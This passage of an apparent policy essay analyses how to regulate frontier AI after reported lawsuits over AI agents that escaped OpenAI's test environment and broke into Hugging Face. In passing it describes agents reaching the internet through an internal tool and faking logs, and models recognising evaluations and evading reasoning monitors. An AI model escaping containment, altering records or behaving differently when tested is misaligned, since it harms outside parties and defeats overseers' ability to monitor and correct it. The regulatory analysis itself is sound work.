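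The lawsuit gives California another way to get the records, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand them over and punish it if it refuses. The most useful records would probably be messages between employees from May 26 to July 10. If someone warned that agents had reached the internet and a manager told the team to continue, the state would have strong evidence of carelessness. If the engineers honestly thought they had fixed the problem on July 5, OpenAI would have a better defense.

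### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that Anthropic, Meta and Google have said their models staged similar attacks. There is also some evidence that weak monitoring was common. METR and similar groups told Congress that many developers mainly use other AI systems to watch the models they test, or rely on written instructions to restrain them, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

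This would help OpenAI show that it wasn't unusually careless. But under *The T.J. Hooper*, a whole industry can be careless at once. The answer also hurts OpenAI, because a danger that every major lab has identified is a recognized one.

The complaint about being singled out is probably less persuasive in court than in public. M.D. Anderson could demand an explanation for uneven treatment because a federal agency had fined it directly, whereas California has to persuade a judge. Bonta could also argue that the cases differ, because Anthropic's agents reached outside organizations through a contractor's misconfigured environment, while OpenAI allegedly restarted its own tests after finding that agents had compromised a tool.

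### What the court could order

California is seeking an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, OpenAI's profits from the alleged practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. Unlike the FTC, California can seek a penalty for a first violation of its open-ended duty. The total penalty depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation.

| If one violation is | Number | Maximum penalty |
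|---|---|---|
| A loss of control in testing | 80 | $200,000 |
| An agent that took part in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| A person who saw a misleading safety claim (invented number) | 1 million | $2.5 billion |

The largest penalties would come from misleading statements. If the court counted each incident as one violation, the penalty for 80 losses of control would be $200,000, a fifth of the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53. OpenAI's profits from unsafe testing would also be hard to calculate, because tests don't earn money directly.

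The injunction may matter more than the money, but it has to be specific enough to enforce. According to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI is responding to the incident by building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access, and spending more on monitoring models' written reasoning. A judge could start by turning these measures into definite requirements, for example by stating which connections a test may have. OpenAI might argue that an order is unnecessary because it has already made these changes. The state would answer that an order would stop the company from reversing them.

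### A nonprofit borrows the hacking law

The LASST suit also uses the Unfair Competition Law, but it relies on the law's ban on unlawful practices. The group alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer crime statute, which forbids anyone to "knowingly and without permission" access a computer or cause someone to access it. If LASST can prove a violation, it doesn't need to show what a reasonable developer would have done. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

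*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the group's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Since January 1, 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore can't simply blame the agents, but it can still argue that it did not foresee the break-in. The word "knowingly" also gives OpenAI a defense, since it says it learned of the attack from the victim.

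LASST, unlike the state, is a private party, so it must also have lost money or property to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. To meet this requirement, the group says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing people about the incident. A court may decide that this isn't enough. LASST sued anyway because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, hadn't.

The group wants an injunction barring OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing any computer without authorization, directly or through its agents. This is close to an outcome standard, and it lets the company decide how to comply. But if the injunction had been in force in July, OpenAI could have argued that it hadn't violated the order because it didn't know about the attack.

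### Florida's case over ChatGPT

In Florida's case against OpenAI, Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters and exploited children, and that OpenAI sold it as safe anyway. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) opens by disputing OpenAI's advice page for parents, and it names the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. According to Andhov's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?*, Florida also alleges that OpenAI's own documents had warned since at least 2023 that the model could coach people on committing crimes, and that Altman overruled safety staff.

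PPC Land's *florida sues openai and sam altman over chatgpt public safety risks* (2026) lists ten claims in Florida's complaint, including unfair and deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida's test for unfairness has the same three parts as the FTC's. The complaint also calls the company's practices "immoral, unethical, oppressive", which resembles the wording of the FTC's older test.

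California can easily prove who broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI accepts that its agents did, but the known damage is limited. Florida alleges more serious harm, including deaths, but will find it harder to prove that OpenAI caused them, because a person who kills someone after talking to ChatGPT also chose to kill. Florida will have to prove that the company's carelessness was a substantial cause, and OpenAI can argue that the person would have done the same without a chatbot.

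Florida's negligence claim is also very broad. The state alleges that OpenAI had to "take all reasonable precautions" and failed to do so through an unsafe design, inadequate testing and a lack of warnings. As in *National Realty*, the state will probably need to name a precaution that would have helped. Elsewhere the complaint is more precise. Florida accuses OpenAI of failing to require "adequate" age verification and, in the next item, of failing to require any at all. If OpenAI required none, Florida could prove that without expert testimony on what is adequate.

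Another claim rests on duties in a federal law on children's privacy. A company covered by that law must get "verifiable parental consent" before it collects personal information from a child under 13. This requirement is more open-ended than it looks, because the law defines that consent as "any reasonable effort" to inform a parent and get permission, taking available technology into account. The court would have to decide what was reasonable if OpenAI made a weak effort, but not if it made none.

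Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and "willful" includes cases where a company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Uthmeier has said the total could reach billions of dollars. Reaching $1 billion would take at least 100,000 violations, which is possible only if the court counts something like each user or each conversation as a separate violation.

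On September 28, after the Hugging Face incident, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. The injunction would go far beyond fixing ChatGPT's age checks. Florida would need to connect the development of new models to the harms in its June complaint, and the court would have to specify who counts as independent and what they must oversee.

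OpenAI points to its protections for minors, including parental controls and a tool that predicts a user's age. These may help its defense, but Florida can ask whether they worked and why the company didn't introduce them sooner.

### Does European law exempt research?

The European Commission has been asking whether the EU's AI Act covers similar incidents. In October 2026 The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Opening an investigation would not mean the Commission had found that either company broke the law.

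Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply because Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, so the exemption seems to fit. If it does, the Act's broad duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk wouldn't apply to the tests, however a court interpreted that duty.

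The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing that a developer does outside a laboratory or simulated environment in order to gather data. The attack on Hugging Face happened in the real world, but it may not count as such testing because OpenAI did not intend its agents to escape.

The Commission has a better argument from the rest of the Act. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk, so the notice can be due before release. That duty would make little sense if the whole Act began to apply only on release day, but it shows only that some duties start before then. The Commission could avoid much of the problem by investigating whether the companies' security around their released models was adequate, though that might leave out the tests that caused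 the trouble.

### Proposals to change California's law

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

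The proposal combines a fairly precise trigger, a serious incident, with open-ended duties. A serious incident would mean conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The definition wouldn't require anyone to be hurt, and the Hugging Face attack would clearly meet it. Unless the law also specified how closely a developer must monitor its agents and how strong its security must be, a regulator would again have to prove what was reasonable.

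Because of the word "and" in OpenAI's definition, an incident wouldn't count if agents knocked a hospital's website offline but couldn't reach any private data. OpenAI used a broader test when it notified 100 outside organizations about its models' behavior in September. According to Duball, it included cases in which a model had bypassed security controls or might have made an online service less available. A legislature could start from that wording.

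Bonta and a state senator announced their own bill in early December. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes it as an attempt to slow down AI development and manage the risks better, with "speed limits". These limits would be rules only if the bill fixed something measurable, such as how much computing a developer may use or how long it must wait between training a model and releasing it. A ban on developing AI faster than is safe would be an open-ended standard, like California's Basic Speed Law.

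## Would technical rules fixed in advance be easier to enforce?

A regulator could avoid much of the argument about reasonable care if the law named the required precaution. Data security regulators have moved from broad duties to specific ones, such as encrypting customer data. Their experience supports rules for some precautions, but rules can take years to write. Research on nursing homes also suggests that inspectors may apply a long list of rules less consistently than a short list of broad standards.

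### Bambauer's three conditions

Most writers on technology law prefer open-ended standards because technology changes faster than law. A rule that requires one product can also force companies to replace working systems and give the product's maker a captive market. The law professor Bambauer (2010), in *Rules, Standards, and Geeks*, accepts these objections for some tasks but argues that rules are better for data security when three conditions hold:

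- doing the minimum that the rule requires prevents most of the harm
- the rule stays effective for a long time
- a regulator can check compliance cheaply and accurately.

Bambauer's main example is encryption. A thief who steals an encrypted laptop probably can't read the data on it, and an inspector can usually see whether a file is readable. Encryption methods can also last. The one the US government adopted in 1976 withstood commercial attackers until the late 1990s. But a new mathematical discovery could make a method insecure without warning.

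Another example is a rule requiring companies to log who opens or changes each record, when, and from where. The log doesn't prevent theft, but it shows afterward what a thief took. Bambauer thinks some breaches will always happen, so regulators should concentrate on limiting the damage. Bambauer would leave software design, however, to open-ended standards, because companies run old and custom-built systems and new attacks appear constantly.

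The word "encrypt" covers weak methods as well as strong ones, including simple ciphers from the sixteenth century. Specifying the key length helps, but not always enough. *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw, 2014) points out that Microsoft Office 2003 used a 128-bit key in such a flawed way that an attacker could read the files with minimal effort. A company that relied on this encryption would probably still have met the legal definitions of encryption at the time.

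Bambauer suggests combining a rule with an open-ended standard when the rule may go out of date. The law could require everyone to use at least 256-bit encryption, and to use stronger encryption wherever that is good industry practice. A company that used weaker encryption than the rule requires would be liable without any debate about reasonableness. A plaintiff could still argue that a company that met the rule was careless, but would have to prove it in the usual way.

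In a later essay, Bambauer (2021) argues that regulators should focus on obvious failures. It doesn't take deep expertise to see that a company using "company123" as a password has broken its security obligations.

### What the FTC added to a flexible rule

The FTC's Safeguards Rule, a regulation for financial firms, began in 2002 as an open-ended standard despite its name. Each firm had to write a security program "appropriate to" its size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data. The LabMD order, which a court later found too vague to enforce, used much the same words.

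The FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021) made the duty more specific by adding named controls while keeping the general wording.

| Subject | 2002 version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Not named | Encrypt customer information in storage and when sending it outside the firm |
| Logging in | Not named | Use multifactor authentication for access to information systems |
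| Risk assessment | Identify reasonably foreseeable risks | Do so in writing, using specified criteria |
| Person in charge | One or more employees | One "Qualified Individual" |

Industry groups objected that the FTC's changes to its Safeguards Rule were too prescriptive and would soon be outdated. The FTC replied that most of the new elements were "high-level principles" and that only encryption and multifactor authentication were more prescriptive. Even these two requirements have exceptions. According to Kelley Drye's *GLBA Safeguards Gets a Makeover*, a firm that can't feasibly encrypt its data may use comparable controls if its Qualified Individual approves them.

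The encryption duty is still useful despite the exception. If a firm has unencrypted customer files and nobody approved an alternative, the FTC can prove a violation from those two facts. If somebody did approve one, the FTC has to argue that it wasn't comparable. Most firms will probably encrypt because it is cheap. NYU's *The FTC's Strengthened Safeguards Rule* (2021) reports that the FTC pointed to numerous free or low-cost tools.

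The FTC also had to decide how precisely to define encryption. A car dealers' association wanted to allow any method that made data unreadable. The FTC refused because firms could then have counted data as encrypted even if a common program could unscramble it. Its definition doesn't name a method, but requires encryption to be "consistent with current cryptographic standards". The FTC also didn't ban login codes sent by text message, but it declined to endorse them because an endorsement might have excused firms from considering the risks.

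The process took more than five years. The FTC asked for comments in September 2016, proposed the changes in April 2019, held a workshop in July 2020 and published the final version in December 2021. It later added a duty to report certain security events, after proposing a 30-day limit for reporting them (FTC, 2023).

### The health security rule is still waiting

HHS, the federal health department, is trying to make a similar change to its Security Rule for health data under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. The rule includes the encryption requirement that HHS failed to enforce against M.D. Anderson. The rule dates from 2003, and HHS last revised it in 2013, according to McCarter & English's *Proposed HIPAA Security Rule Amendments*.

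HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) proposed an overhaul of the Security Rule in January 2025. Alston & Bird's *HIPAA Security Rule* (2025) calls the proposed requirements "prescriptive, strict". HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* says the department considered court decisions affecting enforcement, among other things. The M.D. Anderson ruling, in which the court told HHS that it could propose a different rule, was probably one of them.

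HHS had planned to finish its changes to the HIPAA Security Rule in May 2026. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government has reclassified the proposal as a "long-term action". The old rule stays in force in the meantime. Even the new projection of July 2027 may be optimistic, since Alder's *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (2026) calculates that changes to the related Privacy Rule took almost six years from proposal to final version.

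Some of the industry's objections concern vagueness. EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), from a group of companies that make electronic health record software, criticizes the proposal for requiring encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. Both agencies thus tried to write a rule but left its main requirement open-ended, because a named method might become obsolete before they could change the rule.

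An AI agency could face the same delays. HHS will have taken two and a half years to write its rule if it meets its new target. If an AI agency took that long to write a testing rule, companies would have replaced the models it had studied by the time the rule took effect.

### Thaw's comparison of flexible and prescriptive regulation

Thaw tried to measure which kind of security regulation prevents more breaches. The flexible kind were the health and financial rules, under which each organization writes its own security program. The prescriptive kind were state laws that require organizations to notify people whose data is accessed without authorization. These laws exempt encrypted data, so many organizations treat them as a command to encrypt, even though they don't directly order any precaution.

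The study used 2,107 breaches at American organizations from 2000 through 2010. Of these, 810 were in health care and finance. Those sectors already had flexible regulation when the state laws took effect, so they had both kinds afterward. The other 1,297 breaches were at organizations that mostly had only the state laws.

Reported breaches rose until about the summer of 2008, as organizations learned that they had to report them, and then fell. The slope of the decline was 0.59 for organizations with only the state laws and 0.15 for those with both kinds of regulation. Thaw takes the slower fall as a sign that health care and finance started with better security and so had less to improve. On that reasoning, both kinds together may be "as much as four times more effective" than the state laws alone.

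The figure of four is weak evidence. It is the ratio of the two slopes, and the smaller slope was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). A slower fall could also mean that hospitals and banks improved less. The slopes are based on total breaches, not breaches per organization, so part of the difference may come from the groups' sizes. Thaw acknowledges that moderate changes to the starting dates he chose altered the ratio, that nobody knows how many attacks each group faced, and that the breach database was compiled informally.

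Interviews with nine chief information security officers in 2008 and 2009 are more informative about how rules work inside a company. One, at a large health care organization, said the notification laws had made it encrypt 40,000 laptops "in a very short period of time". Another described security spending moving from the rest of the budget to encryption, whether or not anyone used the data. Thaw compares the result to a bank that locks its vault but leaves a back window open.

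The officers also had trouble with open-ended duties. They liked choosing their own precautions, but "reasonable" security was so undefined that they struggled to justify asking for more money. Thaw recommends combining definite rules with open-ended duties. The interviews support that advice better than the slopes do, because the interviews show that a definite rule got quick results on one problem but drew money away from others.

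There is little other research to settle whether technical rules fixed in advance would be easier to enforce. In a review for the UK government, Decker found only limited empirical work that systematically examines how goal-based and rule-based regulation are applied.

### When inspectors had too many rules

Rules are supposed to make enforcement consistent, so that two inspectors who see the same facts reach the same result. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) tested that assumption in nursing homes.

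In 1987 Australia adopted 31 broad standards for nursing homes. One called for a "homelike environment", and another for staff to respect residents' dignity. Critics called them "motherhood statements", and the Braithwaites expected inspectors to disagree about whether homes met them. To test this, they sent an experienced nurse into about 50 homes at the same time as the government's inspectors. The nurse and the official team rated each standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action, without discussing their ratings.

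The two sides' total scores for each home had a reliability of 0.93, where 1 is perfect consistency. They gave the same rating on the homelike environment standard in 88% of homes, and in 94% after they compared notes.

American inspectors had far more specific requirements. By 1986 there were over 500 federal requirements, and most inspectors were checking more than a thousand once state requirements were included. Yet three American studies found that different teams often cited different violations.

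| Study | How the inspections were arranged | Overlap between the teams |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 20 homes | Federal team came about a month after the state team | 8% of all violations cited |
| Tennessee, 21 homes | Second team came a day after the first | 25% of the regulations the first team cited |
| New York and Massachusetts, 13 homes | Both teams came at the same time | 58% of violations cited |

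These percentages aren't comparable with 0.93. The American studies measured agreement on individual items, and two teams can disagree about those while giving a home similar total scores. Conditions in Wisconsin may also have changed between visits. But the Australian teams agreed well on individual standards too, so the different measures probably don't explain the whole gap.

The Braithwaites watched more than 100 inspections in the two countries and concluded that the number of requirements was itself a cause of inconsistency, because nobody can check a thousand things in one visit. American inspectors forgot many of the rules, and each noticed mainly those related to their own profession, so a team with a pharmacist found pharmacy violations. They often decided that something was wrong and then searched for a rule to cite. A long list gave them more discretion, because they could choose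 how many violations to cite for one problem. In one home, the food problems looked so serious that the team left them for a dietician to inspect later, and marked every dietary rule as met so that it had time for the rest of its work.

Detailed instructions also made inspections easier to manipulate. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, managers could raise the count by wheeling in sleeping residents. A New York study counted it as an error when an inspector found poor bedsore treatment by watching the care, because the instructions said to look only at the patient's chart.

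Australian teams had few enough standards that they could discuss the evidence on each one, and they had to explain their ratings to the nursing home's managers. Training also helped, since 93% of the country's directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards.

The study covered only two Australian states, and the Braithwaites suspected that inspectors in different states would agree less. It also measured agreement among inspectors, not success in court. Still, it suggests that experts with shared training may disagree about what is reasonable less often than Judge Tjoflat assumed in *LabMD*.

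An AI regulator would find it hard to copy the Australian system soon. Australian inspectors can see how residents live and ask whether they like the food, but AI inspectors can't observe the chance of a future catastrophe. The study is better evidence for keeping any list of AI rules short. It doesn't show that inspectors would disagree about a single simple rule, such as one on internet access during hacking tests.

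### What 10²⁶ operations no longer measures

The AI safety laws already contain one important technical rule, the training threshold that decides which models they cover. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

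Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold. Anthropic could therefore remain a frontier developer because of one large model. But several duties apply only to models that cross the threshold. The report due at release covers a new "frontier model", and the definition of catastrophic risk also refers to frontier models. A company that trained its most capable model efficiently could release it without that report, but need one for a weaker model that took more computing. New York and Illinois use the same threshold.

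This assumes that Anthropic counted operations the way SB 53 requires, including fine-tuning and other later training in the total. A different method of counting could move some models over the threshold.

The threshold does poorly on all of Bambauer's conditions. It misses some of the most capable models, so it doesn't reliably catch the main source of risk. It also loses its effect as training becomes more efficient. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year to reach the same ability (an invented rate), matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after, barely above even the EU's threshold. Outsiders also can't easily check compliance. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models have typically been too high, so a regulator would need the developer's own records.

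Computing still has advantages as a trigger. A developer can estimate it before training begins, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Kaplan also called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. California could lower its threshold to the EU's 10²⁵, which would cover more of today's strong models but would eventually become outdated in the same way. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year, beginning by January 1, 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

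### Covering the company instead of the model

A law could instead cover every company that spends more than a set amount on AI research, even if none of its models crosses the computing threshold. SB 53's revenue test matters only for companies that have already crossed that threshold. The table applies three triggers to invented cases.

| Case | Model above 10²⁶ operations | Model above 10²⁵ operations | Company spending $1 billion a year on AI research |
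|---|---|---|---|
| A large laboratory spends $5 billion a year and trains its best model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same laboratory runs agents internally on a small model that took 5 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Yes |
| A start-up spends $200 million a year and trains a very capable model with 3 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | No |
| A retailer spends $1.5 billion a year on software that recommends products | No | No | Yes |

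A trigger based on a company's spending on AI research suits duties that concern how a business works, such as securing its computers or controlling its tests. These duties shouldn't depend on which model an agent uses. Accountants can audit the spending, but the law would have to define AI research and count affiliated companies' spending together. Otherwise, a laboratory could split itself in two to stay below the threshold.

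The spending trigger's weaknesses are that it misses the start-up and covers the retailer. A legislature could exclude the retailer by covering only companies that develop general-purpose models. It could include the start-up by applying the duties to any company that meets either the spending trigger or a computing threshold. It could also let a regulator designate a particularly capable model, as the European Commission can. Designation requires judgment, but a developer would at least know its status once the regulator had decided.

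### A benchmark can wear out in eighteen months

A legislature might prefer to measure capability directly with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems. A law could, for example, require a developer to protect a model against theft once the model solves 80% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI released that benchmark, a set of real programming tasks checked by people, in August 2024.

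Such a rule would have become unreliable. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, which makes them look more capable than they are, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which has the opposite effect. A court could still have calculated the percentage, but it would no longer have measured what the legislature intended.

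Because AI is improving quickly, a threshold that only the best models reach when a bill is drafted may cover ordinary ones by the time the law takes effect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024. A legal threshold would also give a developer a reason to make its model score just below it.

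Developers also use benchmarks to argue that a model is not dangerous. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that companies justify releases partly by pointing to upper limits on risk. A low score on a hard test can support such a limit. Once models solve nearly every available test, the scores no longer show where their abilities end. The post discusses using unsolved problems, but a legislature could hardly say in advance what solving one would show about risk.

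A rule can require testing without naming the test. For example, it could require developers to test every new model for hacking ability, save the results and give them to the regulator within a week. An inspector could check all of that, although choosing a good test would still require judgment.

### Which AI duties could be rules now?

Bambauer's conditions separate the duties that are ready to become rules from those that aren't.

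| Duty | Does the minimum prevent much harm? | Would it last? | Is it cheap to check? | Ready to be a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate hacking tests and record a check before each one | Yes, against ordinary escapes | Probably for years | Yes | Yes |
| Log what agents do, where the agents can't alter the record | It limits the damage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report an agent's break-in within 72 hours | It limits the damage | Yes | Yes, once somebody discovers it | Yes |
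| Allow outside testers 30 days before release | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes | Only as a minimum |
| Withhold a model that scores above a fixed benchmark level | Uncertain | No | Yes | No |
| Release a model only if it is safe enough | Yes, if the judgment is right | Yes | No | No |

The rule on isolation should cover every connection out of the test environment, with a short list of exceptions. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an internal software tool, so a rule that prohibited only direct internet connections would not have covered that route. Kaplow's reasoning also supports a rule here, because developers run these tests often and in similar ways.

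The logging rule is close to the one Bambauer proposed for data. Agents faked logs in the Hugging Face attack, which strengthens the case for the rule. A developer could send the logs to a separate system and use standard mathematical checks to reveal changes. A missing or altered log would then be a violation in itself, so the regulator wouldn't have to prove what the agent had done.

The law should require an incident report for any unauthorized access, whether or not anyone is hurt, so that another break-in like the one at Hugging Face isn't exempt.

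It is easy to check whether a developer allowed 30 days for outside testing, but the right length may depend on the model. A developer could also allow the full period and ignore what the testers find, so the rule would be worth having only alongside a duty to respond reasonably to the results.

Each of these rules should leave a duty of reasonable care in place. Otherwise a developer could spend its money on whatever the rules name, as Thaw's security officers described. The duty would also govern the decision to release a model, which no available measurement can settle.

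## Can the law demand a result and leave the method open?

A technical rule can go out of date when someone finds a better method. An outcome standard, such as a ban on AI agents entering outside computers without permission, lets developers use methods that nobody has thought of yet. The regulator would have to find out whether the developer had achieved the result, but it wouldn't have to judge the developer's methods.

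### Four choices behind every limit

To write an enforceable outcome standard, lawmakers have to choose a result, something to measure, a test and a tolerance. For car exhaust, American regulators want cleaner air, so they measure pollutants from the tailpipe, test cars in a laboratory and tolerate emissions up to a legal limit. An automaker can comply by adjusting the fuel mixture, making the car lighter or installing a pollution control device.

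The wording of the required result affects how much judgment is left. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) compares two possible duties for a railroad with plants growing beside its track. One is to keep the plants from becoming "a fire hazard", and the other is to keep them at least three feet from the track. The first is close to an open-ended standard, while an inspector can check the second with a tape measure.

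Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has studied these duties, which he usually calls "performance standards", for more than twenty years. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), he warns that they can work poorly when nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor performance. Coglianese and Lazer argue that they suit problems where the government can cheaply measure the result, or something closely tied to it. A smokestack with a continuous pollution monitor is one example. For safety, the measurement also has to come before serious harm, because otherwise the regulator can only punish the harm after it happens.

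### New Zealand's leaky buildings

On January 1, 1993, New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building regulations with a code based on results. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the new code was meant to encourage innovation and efficiency.

The change contributed to a crisis involving as many as nearly 90,000 leaky and moldy buildings, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015). *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimate of $11.3 billion for the financial liability. That equals about 6% of New Zealand's annual output and is the lowest of several estimates in *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience*. The highest is $33 billion, based on repairing or replacing 110,000 homes at $300,000 each.

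A wall can pass inspection and start leaking years later. By then, builders may have used the same design in thousands of other homes. Local authorities applied the code separately, and *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* identifies weak feedback loops as part of the problem. Insurers and courts hearing tort claims also had trouble identifying and pricing the causes of the leaks.

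New Zealand kept using outcome standards. In 2004 it adopted a more conservative system that was still based on performance, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*.

### How Volkswagen passed the test

The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) recounts how Volkswagen evaded the American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years, even though regulators could measure car emissions cheaply. Software in its diesel cars detected the laboratory equipment and kept emissions low during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as everyone had assumed.

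A small nonprofit exposed Volkswagen's fraud by paying a university researcher to test two cars on the road. The law expressly banned "defeat devices" like Volkswagen's software, and the company faced a $14.7 billion judgment, according to Coglianese and Nash in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. Once someone had measured the cars' emissions on the road, nobody needed to debate whether Volkswagen had taken reasonable care.

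The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had faced a similar problem in the 1990s. Heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but the EPA alleged that their onboard computers changed the fuel mixture on the road to make the engines more responsive. The manufacturers disputed that these were defeat devices but agreed to pay $83 million. In both cases, the test differed from ordinary driving in ways that a computer could detect.

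### A ban on break-ins

An ordinary outcome test often works for an AI system with one job. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, give the example of an AI-assisted car brake, which could undergo the same test as any other brake. They think such tests fit general-purpose models badly because people use these models in so many ways. A law can still ban a particular result, whatever task the model was doing.

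Unauthorized access to outside computers is a good candidate for a ban that leaves the method of prevention open. A break-in usually leaves traces, and a regulator can count break-ins. Many do limited damage, so the regulator could act on a small one before a large one happens. Under such a ban, OpenAI's admission that its agents broke into Hugging Face would have settled most of the case against the company.

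The regulator still has to learn about the break-in, so a ban alone could reward companies for not looking. Suppose the penalty is $1 million, and the regulator would discover 90% of break-ins at a developer that keeps good logs but only 10% at one that keeps none. The expected penalty for each break-in is $900,000 for the first developer and $100,000 for the second. So the law would also need firm rules on logging and reporting, with a smaller penalty for a company that reports itself promptly.

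The tolerance is harder to choose. A limit of zero is easy to apply, but a careful developer that runs a million tests with a failure rate of one in 100,000 would have about ten violations. A careless one that runs 1,000 tests with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would have about one. A legislature could keep the limit at zero and let the court reduce the penalty for a developer that had a low failure rate and stopped the agent quickly.

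### Proving a one-in-a-million risk

A legislature might also want to limit the chance of a catastrophe to one in a million for each model release. Nobody can measure that chance directly, and a regulator would need a very large number of trouble-free trials to infer it.

If the chance of disaster in each independent trial is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the regulator wants 95% confidence that *p* is below one in a million. It needs enough trials that a model with exactly that risk would have no more than a 5% chance of getting through them all:

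(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives *n* ≈ 3 million. If each release is one trial and developers release 40 models a year, reaching that number would take 75,000 years. Twenty releases without a catastrophe would only rule out a risk above about 14% per release, at the same confidence level.

Test runs are much quicker. Three million runs is about 21 times the number that Anthropic reviewed after the 2026 incidents, so a large developer could probably manage that many. But they would support a claim only about the risk in a single run, and only if the tests resembled real use. If people then gave the model a billion tasks a year, a one-in-a-million failure rate would mean about 1,000 failures a year. Keeping the chance of any failure in a year to one in a million would require a failure rate of about one in a quadrillion per task. Showing that would take about three quadrillion test runs without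 a failure.

Regulators of nuclear plants and other sources of rare accidents therefore rely on predictions, often from computer models of how an accident might happen. A participant in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues summarize warned that this could lead to "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company interprets its model and data in a way that makes its plan look safe. A regulator can guard against this by prescribing how to build the model, but then the company loses some of the flexibility that an outcome standard was meant to give it. For AI, experts don't even agree on which kinds of accident to include. A legal risk limit of one in a million would look exact but lead to the same dispute between experts as Hand's formula for negligence.

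Regulators can instead count smaller events that may warn of a disaster. One unplanned shutdown at a nuclear plant may be harmless, but frequent shutdowns suggest a problem. One agency at the workshop rated companies on such indicators. A company with two "risky" ratings in a row had to propose corrections, and the agency took more control as the risk rose. An AI regulator could count how often agents escape a test environment or disable monitoring. A company that looks harder will find more of these events, so a high count would be a better reason for an inspection than for a fine.

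### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognize a test, but an AI model may learn to do so without anyone intending it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's safety tests, reports increased signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

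A pass mark can be badly misleading if a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, though recognizing a test doesn't prove that it does. Suppose the law lets an agent break its instructions in at most 0.5% of test runs. The agent never breaks them when it recognizes a test, but does so in 2% of the runs it believes are real. If it recognizes 80% of the tests, its measured rate is 0.4%. It passes even though its rate in real use is four times the limit, and running more tests would only make the 0.4% estimate more precise.

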